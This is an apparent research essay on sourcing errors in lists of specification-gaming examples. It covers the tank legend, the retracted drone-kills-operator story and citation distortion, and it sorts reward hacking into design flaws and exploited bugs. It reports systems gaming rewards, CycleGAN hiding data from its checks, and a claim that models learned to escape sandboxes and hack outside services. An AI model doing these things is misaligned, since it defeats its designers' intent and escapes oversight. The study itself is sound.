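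A reader who checked the twitching entry against Sims's paper might even think that the paper refutes it, because the paper describes an accurate method of calculating motion that estimates its own error and adjusts the size of its steps. Lehman and colleagues explain that Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, a simpler step-by-step calculation that built up errors when something moved fast. Swimming creatures exploited these errors by quickly twitching small body parts. Sims probably changed the method because of the twitching, and his paper describes the simulator after the change. Papers often describe the repaired version of a system, so a mismatch like this is weak evidence against a story about the earlier version.

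The "Virtual Creature Bloopers" that Sims also links to may be a better source for all three. These are outtakes in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. If they include these behaviours, each entry could link to the right moment in the video, next to a written source for the reward.

### Football

In the "Football" entry, a player is supposed to score in a one-on-one against the goalkeeper but kicks the ball out of bounds instead. The goalkeeper has to leave the goal to throw the ball back in, which gives the player a clear shot.

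The story may come only from a talk, since the entry adds "Presentation at AAAI" (a large AI conference) to the title of the paper it links to. The paper is about Google Research Football, a simulated football game for training AI systems. The entry credits Michael Cohen but gives no link for him.

The entry doesn't point to any passage in the paper, so it should count as unconfirmed until someone finds one that supports it. The paper is about the right game, by the right people, and could well describe a one-on-one exercise with a goalkeeper, but that would confirm only the system, not the behaviour. A supporting passage would have to mention a player that kicks the ball out on purpose, or at least regularly.

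That detail matters because a badly trained player that can't aim also kicks the ball out of bounds, so the first kick alone doesn't show that the player has found a trick. To tell the difference, a reader would need to know how often the player did this and whether it went on to score from the throw-in. The entry includes neither fact, and it doesn't give the reward.

If the paper doesn't contain the story, an editor can next look for a recording of the talk or its slides, and ask Cohen what he remembers. If there is a recording, the entry could give the timestamp where the speaker describes the behaviour. If Cohen's memory is the only source left, the entry should name him as the source and link to the paper only to explain the game.

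### How many entries have this problem

The entries that came through Lehman and colleagues can be compared with the fuller accounts in the collection. Leaving out the entry on a robot with a disabled gripper, there are 13 to compare. Eleven agree with the collection on the behaviour, the system and the cause, allowing for some shortening. The "Playing dumb" entry describes the behaviour correctly but omits the ending.

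The mushroom entry describes the experiment incorrectly. In the archived copy, neural networks evolved to classify edible and poisonous mushrooms but exploited the order of the data and learned nothing about the "input images". In the collection, the networks controlled agents that had to learn during their lifetime which objects were safe to eat. An apple might be food and a mushroom poison, and the experimenters randomised this in every generation. The collection's account mentions neither images nor sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The entry does describe the trick correctly. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could perform perfectly by treating each object as the opposite of what its last reward had indicated, without looking at the object.

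Some of the eleven entries omit the most interesting part of the source's account. The entry on soft robots that sink into the floor mentions a coarse physics simulation as if the coarseness were a matter of chance. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulation coarse enough to exploit.

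The links are less reliable than the descriptions. The paper behind the three Sims entries doesn't contain the details in them, and the *Nature* paper probably doesn't contain the story about playing dumb. The link for the story in which GenProg deleted the files containing the correct answers is also doubtful. The master list cites a 2013 paper by Weimer alone, whereas Lehman and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer. The 2013 paper may well contain the story too, since Weimer worked on both papers and the entry has quoted phrases that must have come from somewhere. Searching the 2013 paper for those phrases would settle it.

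One of the 13 descriptions is clearly wrong about the experiment, and at least three of the links, probably four, lead to a document that doesn't support the whole entry. These proportions aren't a reliable guide to the rest of the list, because all 13 entries came through one collection whose references make this linking mistake easy, and three of the bad links come from a single decision about which of Sims's works to cite.

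A proper estimate of how often sources support their entries needs a random sample of entries. Medical researchers have measured citation accuracy in journals by taking a random sample of references and reading the works cited. But a rate from medical journals wouldn't transfer to a list of AI examples. Medical papers mostly cite other work to support a claim, and referees and editors may catch some of the errors. A list entry retells an event, often from another list's summary, and usually nobody reviews it. Errors also differ in how much they matter. A citation study would count a link to a background paper as a failed citation, even if the story is true and a collection linked in the same row tells it correctly.

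*Specification Gaming Examples* is short enough that checking every entry makes more sense than estimating accuracy from a sample. Its 62 entries draw on 53 documents. If each document takes about twenty minutes to check, which is a guess, one person could finish in about 18 hours, and several volunteers could share the work.

### An entry that readers can check

Much of that time goes into finding the right passage, and every reader who wants to check the entry has to find it again. The first person who finds it can prevent this by copying the key sentence into the entry and noting where it appears in the source.

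A few entries already do part of this. The World Models entry, about an agent that learned to stop simulated monsters from shooting at it, quotes the paper and names the section, "Cheating the World Model". The entry on a Go program that passes forever links to slide 142 of a presentation, and several others link to a particular second of a video. But of the entries linked to papers, only the World Models entry has a source field that gives the location in the paper.

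The table shows how "Playing dumb" could look after the check.

| Field | Archived copy | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A long paragraph that ends with the organisms still getting past the test | Charles Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutations separately from replication speed, so he deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent in a test environment. The test inputs never changed, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. He finally stopped them by tracking replication rates along each lineage. |
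| Key sentence | None | "The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and halt their replication." |
| Where to find it | None | Page 9 of the preprint, under the heading "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test" |
| Original source | Wilke et al., 2001 | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 |
| Background | None | Wilke et al., 2001, for the research that Ofria was doing at the time |

The quoted sentence is a better choice than the more colourful one about playing dead because it contains both the behaviour and its cause. The entry includes the heading as well as the page number because page numbers change between versions of a paper. The *Nature* paper stays in the entry for anyone who wants to know what the organisms were for, but readers no longer have to search it for a story it probably doesn't contain.

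Filling in the key sentence also forces whoever writes the entry to open the source. Whoever wrote the falling creatures entry would have found Sims's warning, noticed that it doesn't mention tall creatures, and looked for the account that does. Whoever wrote the "Football" entry would have had to find the kick out of bounds in the paper or admit that they had only heard about it in a talk.

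## How errors spread through talks, blogs and citations

An entry can also be wrong because the story was already wrong when someone submitted it. People may have retold it for years in talks, blog posts and textbooks, and any of them may have changed it. A well-documented example is the story of a neural network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. The archived copy of the master list doesn't include it, and it wouldn't fit there, because the problem was biased data and not a faulty objective. In the story, the researchers wanted the network to label photographs correctly and trained it to do that, but the photographs with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another.

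*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the tank story, from recollections of the 1960s to a 2017 newspaper article, so a reader can follow how it changed.

### From a question to a fact

The oldest part of the record is a real project from 1962 and 1963, when Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. It consisted of layers of threshold logic units, which switch on when the weighted sum of their inputs is high enough. Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper about it in 1964. In 1991, Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough for the US Army agency behind the project to classify the final reports. The money he had expected for the next stage then went to a group working on a rival optical method. Neither the paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure.

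In February 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used the tank story in his writing about AI risk, to say that the story came from him. He said he had been at a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where someone presented a "random net" that could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end of the talk, Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he didn't claim that anyone had tested this.

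Very few records of the story survive from the next three decades. Chris Brew recalled in 2017 that he had heard it in 1984, with pigeons in place of the neural network. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, seems to have told it in a BBC documentary of November 1991. The earliest printed version in the collection is a 1992 article in which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being the study of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same words in a book published that year, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. But jefftk noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the book leaves out "the legend of". The book therefore presented the story as history, and it gave no reference.

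Others then repeated the tank story in places where people expect facts. Three chemists put it in a 1994 tutorial on neural networks and cited a BBC television programme. In 2002, a lecturer at Rice University told students a version set in the Gulf War. Linda Null and Julia Lobur's computing textbook, first published in 2003, describes a tank detector and then says the US military carried out "a research project exactly like the one we just described". In October 2017, the *New York Times* retold the story in an article about a program that tried to guess people's sexual orientation from their photographs. The article called it a "classic parable" but described the Army's program and the analysts' discovery as real events.

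Many of the people who told the story doubted it. In September 1994, Fernando Pereira asked on a mailing list about computer risks whether anyone knew if it had really happened. Neil Fraser, whose 1998 version is one of the most detailed, wrote that it might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter", which is an argument about teaching more than about evidence. People repeated the story without these doubts, which made it a shorter and better anecdote, and each new sceptic had to think of them again.

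### What Branwen infers

Branwen combines these pieces into one account. Fredkin attended a talk by Kanal and Randall and asked his question, which nobody could answer at the time. Fredkin or someone else who was there repeated it, and over time people came to repeat the question as a finding. Kanal and Randall might have corrected the rumour by publishing more about their system, but the Army had classified the work and they had moved on to other things. The story lacked details, so people who retold it had to supply them, including how the researchers discovered their mistake. A version eventually reached Dreyfus, and after he published it, careful writers took their details from him.

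The project, the 1964 paper and the printed versions from 1992 onwards are documented. Fredkin's email is too, but it is evidence of what he remembered after fifty years. What happened to the story between the meeting and Dreyfus is inference, except for what two people remembered. Brew recalled the pigeons, and an anonymous reader recalled hearing the story from a university lecturer in 1990.

The speaker's identity is also inferred, because Fredkin named nobody. His description doesn't fit Kanal's system especially well. He remembered a trained random net, but Kanal's team set the weights with statistical methods instead of training the system step by step. Fredkin may have used the phrase loosely, or another group may have given the talk. Branwen thinks a second tank project is unlikely, because after half a century it should have left spin-offs or declassified reports.

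It matters who gave the talk, because Kanal and Randall's system probably couldn't have made the mistake Fredkin suspected. Their method used an edge-detecting filter to reduce each photograph to black and white before classifying it. Kanal's team wrote in a 1962 report that this filter "eliminates absolute brightness scale", so the classifier could hardly have relied on a picture's overall brightness. If someone else gave the talk, Fredkin may have been right, and a network may have learned to detect sunshine without anybody confirming it. The usual story would still be false, because in it the researchers discover the mistake.

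jefftk shows how easily a sceptic can go wrong on the dates. In 2015 he argued that the story was probably invented, partly because nobody could have attempted such a project more than five or ten years before 1992. Two years later a commenter pointed him to Kanal and Randall's paper, and he added a note to his post admitting that people had worked on this much earlier than he thought. He had used dates more successfully against another candidate, an Army data collection at Fort Carson, whose report is from November 1993. The story was already in print by then. His other reasons still stand. Many people would have worked on such a project, but none of them has come forward to set the record straight, and the story flatters an audience that likes to feel cleverer than the experts.

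### What the differences between versions show

The table compares seven versions of the tank story from *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Besides those above, it includes one by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and two from introductory books by Gordon Rugg and Blay Whitby, who both warned readers that the story was probably a legend or myth.

| Version | What the photographs showed | What the network learned | How the failure came to light |
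|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows, because the tanks were there on a sunny day | New photographs of the same woods |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Flattering portraits versus blurry spy photographs | Unmanned tanks shot at everything or at nothing |
| Null and Lobur, 2003 | Landscapes with and without hidden tanks | The colour of the sky, because the tanks were there on a cloudy day | More tests, because the Pentagon was suspicious |
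| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine versus winter gloom | A demonstration for the military |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Darker prints, because a laboratory developed two rolls of film differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | An army range with and without tanks | The angle of the shadows in the morning and afternoon | The network "found" a tank that was completely out of sight |
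| *New York Times*, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Brightness | Analysts worked it out later |

Versions of the tank story differ on whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under clouds. They also differ on the decade, the number of photographs, and whether the camera was on the ground, in an aircraft or on a satellite.

The versions of the story agree on little except the moral. If there had been a report, its readers would still have misremembered some of it, but they would agree on basic details such as the place, the date and the number of photographs. The versions also become more detailed as they get further from the supposed event. Fredkin remembered two pictures of a field. By 1998 the story had 200 photographs, half of which the researchers had locked in a vault. Someone who retells a story decades later, without a new source, is more likely to have invented such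 details than to have recovered them.

Differences between versions of a story are only weak evidence against it. The Roomba quotation exists in two wordings, and descriptions of Eurisko's fleet contradict each other, but readers can check the quotation against a tweet and the descriptions against a published fleet list. Citations for the tank story go back only to Dreyfus or to a more recent source, so nobody can say which version is wrong. The tank story looks like a legend because it has many versions and no document to compare them with.

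Minsky's version comes from a three-minute video in which he tells two stories. In the first, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to tell scores of Bach's chorales from those by students at a conservatory. Minsky looked through the data and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page gave away the answer. In the second, he attributes the tank detector to "one of our research institutions" and names no one. An editor who added both stories to a list would link to the same video for each, even though Minsky witnessed only the first.

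### A classifier that was bad on purpose

People tell a similar story about a neural network that learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by looking for snow. This one has a source that anyone can read, a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues about LIME, a method for showing which parts of an image a classifier relied on. They wanted to know whether LIME would help people spot a bad classifier, so they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", according to the passage quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all the participants realised that the network was using the snow, and their trust in it fell.

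In 2017, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this story in a blog post as an example of a network that "learned incorrectly". Branwen thinks Nikolaychuk misremembered his source.

He described the system and its behaviour correctly, so a quick comparison with the paper might not reveal the problem. But presenting a staged failure as an accident reverses the lesson. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that people can catch this kind of mistake if they have the right tool, whereas in the retelling the researchers make the mistake themselves. The difference matters because a staged failure shows only that a mistake can happen, while accidents give some evidence of how often it happens to people who are trying to avoid it.

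### The drone that attacked its operator

The tank story has no first-hand account. A story that went around the world in June 2023 seemed to have an excellent one.

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone whose job was to destroy surface-to-air missiles, with a human operator making the final decision. In his account, the drone got points for each missile it destroyed and missed out on points whenever the operator refused permission, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* quotes his opening words as "We were training it in simulation".

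If this were true, it would be an ideal entry for the master list because it has a clear reward, a clear intention and a second loophole that opened when someone closed the first.

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), the Society's report of the conference, made the story public. On 1 June, Willison (2023) quoted a passage from it on his blog. According to the passage, an AI-enabled drone in a simulated test attacked its operator after deciding that his refusals were interfering with its mission. The press reported the story the same day.

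The news site Vice corrected its story quickly and logged the time of each change. At 8:37 p.m. on 1 June, its editors put quotation marks around "kills" in the headline and stressed that nobody had died. At 12:55 a.m. they added a denial by the Air Force. By 7:30 a.m. they had a statement from the Society, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

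The official explanations don't quite match. An Air Force spokesperson said that reporters had taken Hamilton's comments out of context, and the Air Force later blamed "inaccurate reporting". But in the quotation the Society published, Hamilton said that "we" were training the drone, so the simplest explanation is his own, that he said something untrue. The sources that covered the affair contain no evidence of a real test that the Air Force made him disavow, and experts had doubts before the correction. Paul Scharre, who has written several books on military AI, told DefenseScoop that his first reaction was to ask what had happened.

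The story would have passed the test of asking who observed the behaviour. Hamilton had the right job, spoke in the first person and had his name on the account. The set-up might have raised suspicion. For a drone to learn this behaviour, someone would have to build a simulation in which it could shoot its own operator and in which the refusals stopped once the operator was dead. The drone would have to try this during training and find that it increased its reward. The tower would have to work the same way. Anyone who built such a simulation probably already had the outcome in mind. Scharre made a related point, that agents in real cases usually take their directions literally or find a hack in the reward, and rarely show the higher-level understanding that would lead them to turn on a controller.

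Scharre's own example was a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. This is presumably the story in the master list's "Tetris pass" entry. He told it from memory, in an interview about a story that someone else had got wrong in a talk. Readers of the interview have no source for it, though there's no reason to think it false.

How well the correction spread depends on the text:

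- Vice corrected its headline and its story, but the page's address still contains the original claim that a drone killed its operator in a simulated test.
- The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* has a corrected headline above an opening sentence in which an officer still "says that a simulated test saw a drone attack its human controllers".
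- Willison put a note marked as an update directly under the quotation, so anyone who copies the passage will probably see it.
- Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* dealt with a tweet that contained a screenshot of the Society's report. The Society added its correction to the web page on 2 June, but nobody can add one to a screenshot.
- PolitiFact checked the claim, including the part about the tower, and quoted the Society's correction of 2 June.

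Even an article that carried the correction could add a new error. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) states that Hamilton "said he saw a simulated test". The Society's report had used "saw" as a figure of speech, writing that the test "saw" a drone attack. Someone probably misread that sentence, and anyone who traces the story through the Defense One article will find what looks like a clear statement that Hamilton watched the test.

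These texts date from the weeks when the correction was in the news. Even then, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that it had undone the damage. A few years later, a writer may remember the drone story but not the correction.

### What citation studies have found

Researchers in other fields have studied this process in detail. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) maps how papers cited one another in support of the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the claim, and classified their 675 citations about it as supportive, neutral or critical.

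Four papers with data supporting the claim, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the citations to data on the question. The other 6% went to six papers with data that weakened or contradicted the claim. The same laboratory had written two of those six, so other researchers were citing its work but passing over its unwelcome results. The laboratory itself never again cited one of the two.

Greenberg also traced more than 220,000 citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. Of these, 95% passed through four review papers that came from a single research group and contained no new data. He called this amplification, because supporting citations increased while the evidence stayed the same. Citing several lists for the same experiment has the same effect.

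The closest parallel to the tank story in Greenberg's work is a smaller claim, that β amyloid appears before the other signs of the disease. One paper had said that the deposits "may represent early changes", and later papers cited it as showing that they came first. Greenberg called this conversion of a hypothesis into a fact by citing it "citation transmutation". Dropping a word like "may" or "legend" is enough to cause it. Nine of the 37 citations for the smaller claim were what he called dead end citations, because they led to papers that didn't mention the timing. The link from the master list's "Playing dumb" entry to the *Nature* paper is also a dead end citation, unless the story appears in the full text.

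Greenberg studied one claim about one disease and didn't test whether the claim was true. He classified most of the citations himself, though a second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data. His study shows how a weakly supported belief can spread through legitimate-looking references, but it doesn't measure how many beliefs spread that way.

Other researchers have tried to measure how often citations misrepresent their sources or lack support in them. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate references, cites a study of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% had no support in the article cited. *Telephone Games*, which follows the spread of a statistical measure in psychology, cites a check of 3,347 claims, in which 9.5% completely misrepresented the earlier research.

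A number can spread the same way as a story. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence for it and was not peer reviewed. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited 4,125 times, and in 37 popular pieces. Some writers had changed the number or what it referred to.

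Talks are especially risky sources because they leave little record. For years people quoted William Stewart, a former US surgeon general, as saying that medicine had conquered infectious diseases. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces this to people who recalled his statements aloud more than two decades later, without a transcript. Somebody then published the quotation with a wrong reference, which made it look checkable. Many other prominent people are on record as holding the view, so writers could have quoted them instead. Similarly, writers can illustrate dataset bias with real cases instead of the story about the neural network trained to detect tanks.

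### When the correction is wrong too

Debunkers can spread errors too. *Academic urban legends* (Rekdal, 2014) examines the popular story that people believe spinach is rich in iron because somebody once misplaced a decimal point. Scholars and teachers liked to tell this story as a warning about careless work, but according to Inside Higher Ed's account of the article, there is no evidence that the decimal error occurred. The people who repeated the story had relied on one another's references, just like the people they were criticising.

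*The wrong old narrative* also describes a real decimal error, which appeared in the journal *Science* in 1939 in an article on the iron in dried peas and beans. The nutritionist Arnold Bender may have confused this error with other oddities in the research on spinach and so started the story in the 1970s. That's a guess about one man's memory, much like Branwen's guess about what happened to Fredkin's question. In both cases the original document is real but the link from it to the later story is undocumented, and a careful reader should distinguish the two.

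A sound correction may not help much either. The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, read 613 articles that cited three papers arguing against the effect. Of these articles, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and only 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited the critical paper as if it supported the effect.

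The real picture is probably less bleak than Letrud and Hernes's count suggests, because they counted an article as affirming the effect if it merely discussed how to avoid it, and readers whom the critics convinced would often have stopped mentioning the effect. Still, many authors evidently hadn't read or hadn't understood the paper they cited, so linking to a debunking doesn't guarantee that the next reader will learn of the doubt. Even a caveat in the same sentence as the claim can be lost. Dreyfus used the word "legend" in his article but left it out of his own book.

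### The same process around the master list

People now cite the master list in the same way. In a forum thread, someone asked for the strongest examples, from AI systems in actual use, of behavior that might support claims about AI risk. They pointed out that almost all the examples in existing collections came from demonstrations and toy environments. One answer offered three entries from the master list, starting with the Roomba that drove backwards.

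The answer copied the entry accurately, down to "learnt", and cited the master list. It left out Smingleigh's name and the tweet, so anyone who takes the example from the thread will probably cite the list and not the person who ran the experiment. The example began as a hobbyist's remark about a vacuum cleaner at home, supported only by his word. It became a candidate for the best real-world evidence of a serious risk, although nobody had found out anything new about the Roomba.

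The person who posted it had doubts and wrote "I guess this counts as real-world?" underneath. The other two entries were about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had argued with one user about the date and threatened another, and the poster didn't see what either had to do with specification gaming. But the questioner was collecting evidence for a table on AI risk claims, and such doubts are easy to lose when someone copies an example into a table.

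The Bing entries also matter for a claim about the list's size. According to one machine-written summary, the master list has "hundreds of examples". The archived copy has 62, and the highest figure from Krakovna herself is "over 70", in an undated interview. The summary could still be right, because the list clearly grew after the archived copy was made. The Bing entries aren't in that copy, and one of them mentions December 2022. Only a dated count of the rows in the live spreadsheet can show how much the list has grown.

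Until someone does that, "hundreds" is unsupported, though it may be true. A language model can produce a phrase like this without taking it from any document, or by combining several lists, so there may be no earlier version to trace. People tracing the tank story could at least ask Fredkin.

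## Separating software bugs from failures of the objective

A story can be true, well sourced and accurately summarised and still not be an example of specification gaming. The "Superweapons" entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes how computer-controlled characters in the video game Elite Dangerous acquired absurdly powerful weapons. The entry quotes an explanation that the attacks came from "some form of networking issue" that let the characters merge the properties of different weapons. If that is right, the cause was a network fault, and nothing in the game was working towards a score.

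People mostly cite the list to show that objectives are hard to write, but an example caused by a software bug shows only that software has bugs. So after confirming that an incident happened, a reader still has to work out whether it came from the objective or from a bug.

### Where the curators draw the line

Lehman and colleagues sorted their anecdotes by what had gone wrong. The "misspecified fitness functions" group covers cases where the experimenters had asked for something other than what they wanted, and the "unintended debugging" group covers cases where evolution had exploited an unknown fault in software or hardware. The master list includes seven entries from each group. Lehman and colleagues valued both, because researchers can repair a fault once evolution has exposed it. Robert Feldt's trouble with an aircraft simulator gave him ideas about using evolution to test software.

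Krakovna also separates two kinds of mistake, but she counts both as specification gaming. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post she wrote with colleagues, she explained that at the design level, the reward function has to capture the task. At the implementation level, the designer has to implement that function using correct assumptions about the environment and stop the agent from tampering with it. She has described the boat race as a case of a badly designed score, and an agent that found a bug in the arcade game Q\*bert and collected nearly a million points as a case of "reward tampering".

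That label has more than one meaning. In their DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an agent that manipulates the stored reward function or the preferences of the people it serves. They discuss simulator bugs separately. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* classes both tampering and "reward gaming" as types of "reward hacking". In reward gaming, an agent exploits a misspecified reward function. Readers who find one of these terms in a list should rely on the description of the behaviour.

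Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on correct rewards pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, has a separate spreadsheet. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visited them in that order, and the agent learned that following the expert earned reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the wrong order, the agent still followed it, although it could observe that it was losing reward. The researchers also gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, where it had to ask for the missing values. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

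The reward distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. The boat that circles in the lagoon is gaming its specification and scores well, whereas the agent that follows the anti-expert has misgeneralised its goal and scores badly. The tank story, if it had happened, would have been closer to goal misgeneralisation.

### Four questions for each entry

Four questions settle most cases:

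1. Was anything optimising, such as a training process, an evolutionary search or a planning program?
2. What was the score?
3. Did the behaviour raise the score?
4. Did the designers want something else?

An accident fails at the first question, and goal misgeneralisation usually fails at the third. A surprising solution that does the job fails at the fourth, even if a bug was present. For example, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, and learning took five times as long as before. The arm still reached the target, which was the task, by whipping its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot.

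An entry that passes all four is specification gaming in the broad sense. The cause was an implementation bug if repairing the faulty code, without changing the objective, would stop the behaviour from scoring well. If there is no faulty code to repair, the fault was in the objective.

| Entry | Optimiser and score | Did the behaviour raise the score? | What the designers wanted | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
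| Lego stacking | Reinforcement learning; a fixed reward once the bottom face of the red brick was high enough | Yes | The red brick on top of the blue one | Objective |
| Aircraft landing | Evolutionary algorithm; low stress on aircraft and pilot | Yes, to a perfect score | A quick, smooth stop | Bug (numerical overflow) |
| Q\*bert, blinking platforms | Evolutionary algorithm; points in the game | Yes, to nearly a million | Unclear: good play, or just a high score | Bug in the game |
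| Text generator | Fine-tuning; a reward with its sign reversed | Yes | The opposite of what the code rewarded | Bug in the reward code |
| Superweapons | None mentioned | Not applicable | Presumably normal weapons | Networking fault, so not gaming |
| Oscillator (the evolved radio) | Genetic algorithm; probably how well the output oscillated | Presumably | A circuit that oscillates by itself | Objective |
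| CycleGAN steganography | Neural network training; how well a photograph survives conversion to a map and back | Presumably | A map without a hidden copy of the photograph | Objective |

The answers for the aircraft and Q\*bert come from a paper by Lehman and colleagues. Its co-authors include Feldt and Patryk Chrabaszcz, who worked on the two systems. The Lego answers draw on both the entry and Krakovna's explanation of the reward. The other four rest mainly on the wording of the entries, so anyone who cites one of them should first look up the score in its original source.

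According to the DeepMind post, the agent in the Lego stacking example was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. A reader asked why, in that case, it didn't put the brick upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna answered that the reward was a fixed amount for grasping the brick with its bottom face above 3 cm, so extra height earned nothing and flipping the brick was the easiest way to earn it. She made a note to correct the post. The master list already had the correct threshold. The error doesn't change the example's classification, but the reader found it by asking what the agent would do to maximise the reward as described.

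Feldt wanted to evolve software that controls the brakes on an aircraft carrier's landing cable. He expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied forces so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated no force or stress on the aircraft. With correct arithmetic, the same objective would have given those solutions very poor scores.

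In Q\*bert, the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to move on and the platforms blinked while the agent rapidly gained points. The previous record was around 24,000. The researchers were using the game as a benchmark, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that on a benchmark it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole, but someone who wanted to know how well the method plays Q\*bert would disagree.

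The list's other Q\*bert entry is misleading about the cause. In the entry, the agent lures an enemy off a cliff, earns enough points for an extra life, and repeats this forever, which sounds allowed by the rules of the game. Lehman and colleagues explain that the agent jumps off too, and that a known bug stops the game from counting this as a lost life. A reader who sorted the entry by its description would mistake a software bug for a failure of the objective.

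The passage quoted in the text generator entry describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward. On its own this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped a penalty that normally keeps the text close to ordinary language. The result was fluent text with negative sentiment. The entry calls it "obscene", which the quoted passage doesn't support. The case passes all four questions, yet the model found no trick. It learned what the code rewarded, which was the opposite of what the programmers intended. Krakovna meant the list for clear hacks, and it's doubtful that this is one.

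The explanation quoted in the superweapons entry begins "It appears", and the entry doesn't name the person who gave it. If the characters were choosing the strongest weapons available, something was optimising, and the networking fault only gave them more weapons to choose from. Nothing in the entry suggests that they were, but this could perhaps be checked in the article or with the game's developers.

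In the radio entry, a genetic algorithm that was supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator instead built a receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. No software was faulty, but the experimenters had presumably assumed that any oscillation in the output would come from the circuit itself. The entry doesn't give the fitness function, so readers can't see exactly what that assumption was.

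CycleGAN converts aerial photographs into street maps and back again, and its training rewards a close match between the original photograph and the reconstructed one. The network hid information about the photograph in the map, too faintly for people to see, and used it to reconstruct the photograph. It is unclear how much this hurt anyone. A user who only wanted maps still got them, if the maps were good, but someone who wanted to know whether the network could work out a landscape from a map got a false answer.

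### Whether exploiting a bug counts

Krakovna and colleagues have the best-developed argument for counting bugs as specification gaming. By "task specification" they mean the training environment as well as the reward, so a faulty simulator is a faulty specification. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Some readers find such cases irrelevant because the real world has no simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", in which the designer never thought of some detail. For instance, a system that directs traffic might discover a security hole in routing software that its designers had assumed was sound.

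The radio example supports counting exploited software bugs as specification gaming. The experimenters made much the same mistake as Feldt, since in both cases the algorithm worked in a world that differed from the one the researchers had in mind. Radio waves are not a software bug, but it would be strange to include the radio and leave out the aircraft only because Feldt's surprise came from a computer.

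Their traffic system was hypothetical in 2020, but the worry behind it is no longer hypothetical. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), models at OpenAI have apparently learned that they are generally rewarded for breaking out of their sandbox, working with other models and hacking outside services that might have the answers. The essay describes some hacks as the true maximum of the reward function, which makes the desired behaviour only "metastable", like a ball resting in a shallow dip next to a deeper one. An optimiser would not treat a route through a security hole differently from any other route to the maximum.

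The formal definition of reward gaming doesn't separate software bugs from failures of the objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, compares a proxy reward, which the system optimises, with the true reward. The proxy is ungameable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The paper shows that a proxy is usually still gameable even if it ignores only fine distinctions between roughly equal outcomes. The definition doesn't depend on why the two rewards differ, so it can cover an overflow error as well as a badly chosen bonus.

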